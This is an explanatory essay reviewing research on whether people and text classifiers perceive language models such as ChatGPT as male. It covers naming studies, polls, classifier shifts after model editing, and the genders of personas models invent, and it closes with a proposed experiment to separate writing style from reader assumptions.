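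Women rated the models as slightly more masculine than men did when the instructions were not extreme. For models told to be neither masculine nor feminine, chance would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time, so that difference is weak evidence on its own. But *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) found a difference in the same direction. On a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine), women rated the study's voices 3.45 on average and men rated them 3.17. The voice meant to be ambiguous averaged 3.93, so people can hear an ambiguous machine as masculine because of its sound, whatever its writing style.

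### What people assume about ChatGPT

*ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (Wong and Kim, 2023) reports five preregistered studies with 1,552 people. In the first, participants watched a clip, about a minute long, of ChatGPT providing information, drafting an email, helping with code or summarising an article. Of those who had to choose between male and female, 75% chose male.

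The second study used a different clip and gave some participants a neutral option. Of those, 93% chose neutral, 7% chose male and none chose female. Most people apparently don't think of ChatGPT as male unless a question forces them to pick a gender. Chen and colleagues' request for a full name similarly pushed models to pick one.

Wong and Kim then asked 400 people to give ChatGPT a human first name, telling them only that it was a chatbot that could hold conversations. Participants considered 15% of the names they chose neutral, and 81% of the rest male. The most popular choice was Chad, which sounds like "ChatGPT", but excluding all names that begin with "Ch" only lowered the male share to 78%. Three people chose Hal, perhaps thinking of HAL 9000. If so, fiction influenced their choice through their own memories rather than through the model's training.

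Another 150 people watched ChatGPT summarise an article before naming it, and 85% of their gendered names were male. Chance could easily explain the difference from 81%, so reading a sample of ChatGPT's writing seems to have added little. This bears on a possibility Wong and Kim mention, that men wrote most of ChatGPT's training data and people perceive its output as male. The study doesn't rule this out, because some participants had probably used ChatGPT before, but it does show that people can think of a chatbot as male without having just read anything it wrote.

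Wong and Kim favour a different explanation, that people associate competence with men and warmth with women. In their last study, 300 people saw ChatGPT either summarise a text or comfort a user as a therapist might. Only 31% of those who saw it comfort a user placed it on the male side of the scale. The explanation fits this reversal, but a comforting reply also contains warmer language than a summary, so participants could have responded to the task, the wording, or both.

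People also seem to assume that anything ambiguous is male. Wong and Kim cite research in which participants mostly saw face-like patterns on objects as male. Fadaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Han, Lee and others in which people also assumed by default that gender-neutral chatbots were male, although the chatbot's occupation could change this. Neither default depends on a masculine writing style, and a strong cue such as emotional support could override both.

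A more recent poll found no lean towards male. According to Verasight's *Most Americans say ChatGPT has no gender* (2025), 82% of 1,000 US adults said in December 2025 that ChatGPT has no gender, 7% said it was female and 5% said it was male. The small lead for "female" could be due to chance. But Verasight asked what people believe ChatGPT is, and someone can believe that a program has no gender and still give it a male name. Public impressions and ChatGPT's style may also have changed since 2023, but the two questions are too different to measure a trend.

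### When a classifier calls the text male

A text classifier isn't told that a machine wrote the text, so people's associations between technology and men can't affect its result. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on texts by writers whose gender was known, to test how editing by models changes people's writing. They then asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro to polish the texts, using neutral requests such as to rephrase them or correct the grammar, and ran the classifiers on the new versions.

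The classifiers became worse at identifying the author's gender. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.694 to 0.623, compared with 0.495 for random guessing. The mistakes were also lopsided, with the classifiers predicting "male" too often. The size of this shift was Cohen's *d* of 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.50. Cohen's *d* expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how spread out the scores are:

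*d* = (first average − second average) / standard deviation

A *d* between 0.2 and 0.5 conventionally counts as small. If two groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread and *d* is 0.37, a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% with no difference. The masculine lean of the "neither" models in the chat experiment is about 0.21 on the same scale (0.27 divided by a standard deviation of 1.30).

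The scores seem to come from repeated training runs of the classifiers, so *d* = 0.37 compares the edited texts' shift from female to male with the variation between runs, and does not mean that 37% of the texts changed. The shifts towards older authors (*d* = 1.09) and towards Democrats (*d* = 1.35) were much larger.

A classifier's labels could shift towards "male" even if the models added nothing masculine. If the classifier recognises women's writing by certain turns of phrase and labels everything else male, a model that replaces those phrases with standard ones would make the text look male. This fits the study's broader finding that editing by models makes people's writing more alike, although Sourati and colleagues didn't test this explanation for gender.

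Which writing the classifiers label male also depends on the texts they were trained on. The gender test used 710 texts, the same number as the study's collection from Congress, so the classifiers may have learned how male and female politicians write. Mandell gives an example of a word list that failed on a new set of novels, so the result may not apply to other kinds of text. The models are also several generations old, and they were editing human drafts, whereas a chat assistant answering a question has no draft whose style it could preserve or erase.

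### The experts that models invent

Models lean the other way when they have to make up a person. In *Identity by Design?*, Rampazzo, Ghanbari Haez and colleagues studied a system in which several copies of a language model work on a problem as a team. The model first writes a description of a psychologist. It then plays that psychologist and describes a project manager, several experts and a final decision maker, and these descriptions become the instructions for the other copies. The researchers collected 42,045 descriptions from 13 models.

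When the prompt didn't specify the psychologist's gender, 72% of the psychologists were women and 19% were men. The others were nonbinary or had no clear gender. Spillner also found a surplus of women in ChatGPT's stories about people at work. But most American psychologists are women, which may explain much of the result here. Under the same condition, 58% of the experts were women and 33% were men, while project managers and final decision makers were split almost evenly.

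GPT-4o-mini assigned these genders, and the researchers acknowledge that using one language model to judge the writing of others is circular. The labels were reliable when the prompt specified a gender, matching it for 98% of the female psychologists and 97% of the male ones. They are less certain for descriptions without pronouns, where GPT-4o-mini had to rely on style and content. If it associates empathy with women, it would label an empathetic psychologist as female even when the text doesn't indicate a gender.

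The gender of the psychologist also affected the gender of the rest of the team, in an unexpected direction.

| Psychologist's gender in the prompt | Experts, all models: women / men | All descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4: women / men |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 48% / 47% | 27% / 71% |
| Man | 76% / 18% | 92% / 8% |
| Not specified | 58% / 33% | 23% / 75% |

The models generated more female experts when the psychologist was male, and vice versa, as if balancing the team. This may explain why Claude Sonnet 4 looks like an exception, with 75% men when the prompt specified no gender. That figure is close to the 71% for teams with a female psychologist, so Claude may well have made the psychologist a woman by default and then made most of the other experts men.

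Rampazzo and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4 as more balanced than its predecessor because its overall totals were 44% women and 43% men. But these totals combine strong skews in opposite directions. The first person a model invents is better evidence of its default assumption than an average over a group, because the later members may depend on the earlier ones.

### Models that name themselves

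None of these experiments asked a chat model to choose its own name or gender, which would test the assistant persona more directly. The hidden instructions in the chat experiment prohibited the model from choosing either. Fadaei and colleagues mention reports of models that named themselves or claimed a human gender and race when questioned. Their sources are an investigation of AI agents involved in a hacking incident and a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions.

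These are unusual settings, and people who want a boyfriend or girlfriend are likely to encourage a particular answer. The reports don't show how often an ordinary assistant would choose a male name. Researchers could ask a model for its name in thousands of separate conversations, with and without an option to decline. Because models often reuse a few names, an apparent lean towards one gender might depend largely on a single name.

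### Separating the model's style from the reader's assumptions

Readers might hear an assistant as male because of its writing style, because they read everyone as male by default, or because they associate technology with men. Only the writing style could result from novels in the model's training data. Novels might also have taught readers to read people as male by default, but changing the training data would not alter that.

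An experiment could separate these causes by varying who wrote a reply and whom readers believe wrote it. Half of the replies would come from a chat model and half from people, with equal numbers of men and women. Each reply would carry the label "AI" for some readers and "human" for others. If the causes simply add up, the average rating on the seven-point scale from 0 to 6 is

rating = 3 + *r* + *a* + *m*

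Here *r* is the readers' general lean, *a* is the effect of the AI label on replies that carry it, and *m* is the effect of the model's style on replies it wrote. Suppose human replies average 2.85 with the human label and 2.75 with the AI label, and model replies average 2.80 with the human label. Then *r* is −0.15, *a* is −0.10 and *m* is −0.05, so model replies with the AI label should average 2.70. If their actual average were very different, the label would be changing how readers interpret the style.

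In this invented example, readers would hear the assistant as masculine almost entirely because of their own assumptions. Fadaei and colleagues varied the label in a pilot with 53 usable participants, but they used the pilot only for planning and kept only the AI label in the main experiment. They also found that ratings differed between models, which suggests that style has some effect, at least when models receive instructions about gender.

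Researchers could find out which parts of a style matter by changing one cue at a time. Fujii, Seaborn and Steeds (2024) did this in *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* using Japanese, which has several words for "I" that suggest different genders, ages and levels of formality. They showed 201 people in two regions of Japan short conversations with ChatGPT that used ten of these words. The pronoun alone could change which gender people perceived. English has only one "I", but researchers could remove an apology or an exclamation mark from a reply and change nothing else. They could also tell readers that the same reply came from a coding assistant or a counselling service, which would separate the effect of stereotypes about the task from the effect of the wording.

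Even a clear effect of style would not show that fiction caused it. Testing that would require comparing models trained with and without novels, and the effect might be hard to detect. Ratings of the "neither" models had a standard deviation of 1.30, so researchers would need about 360 independent ratings of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.27 points.

That would be enough only if fiction accounted for the entire masculine lean. If it accounted for a third, a study would need about 3,300 ratings per model. The 2026 experiment had roughly 250 per model at that level. The study would also need several training runs of each kind.
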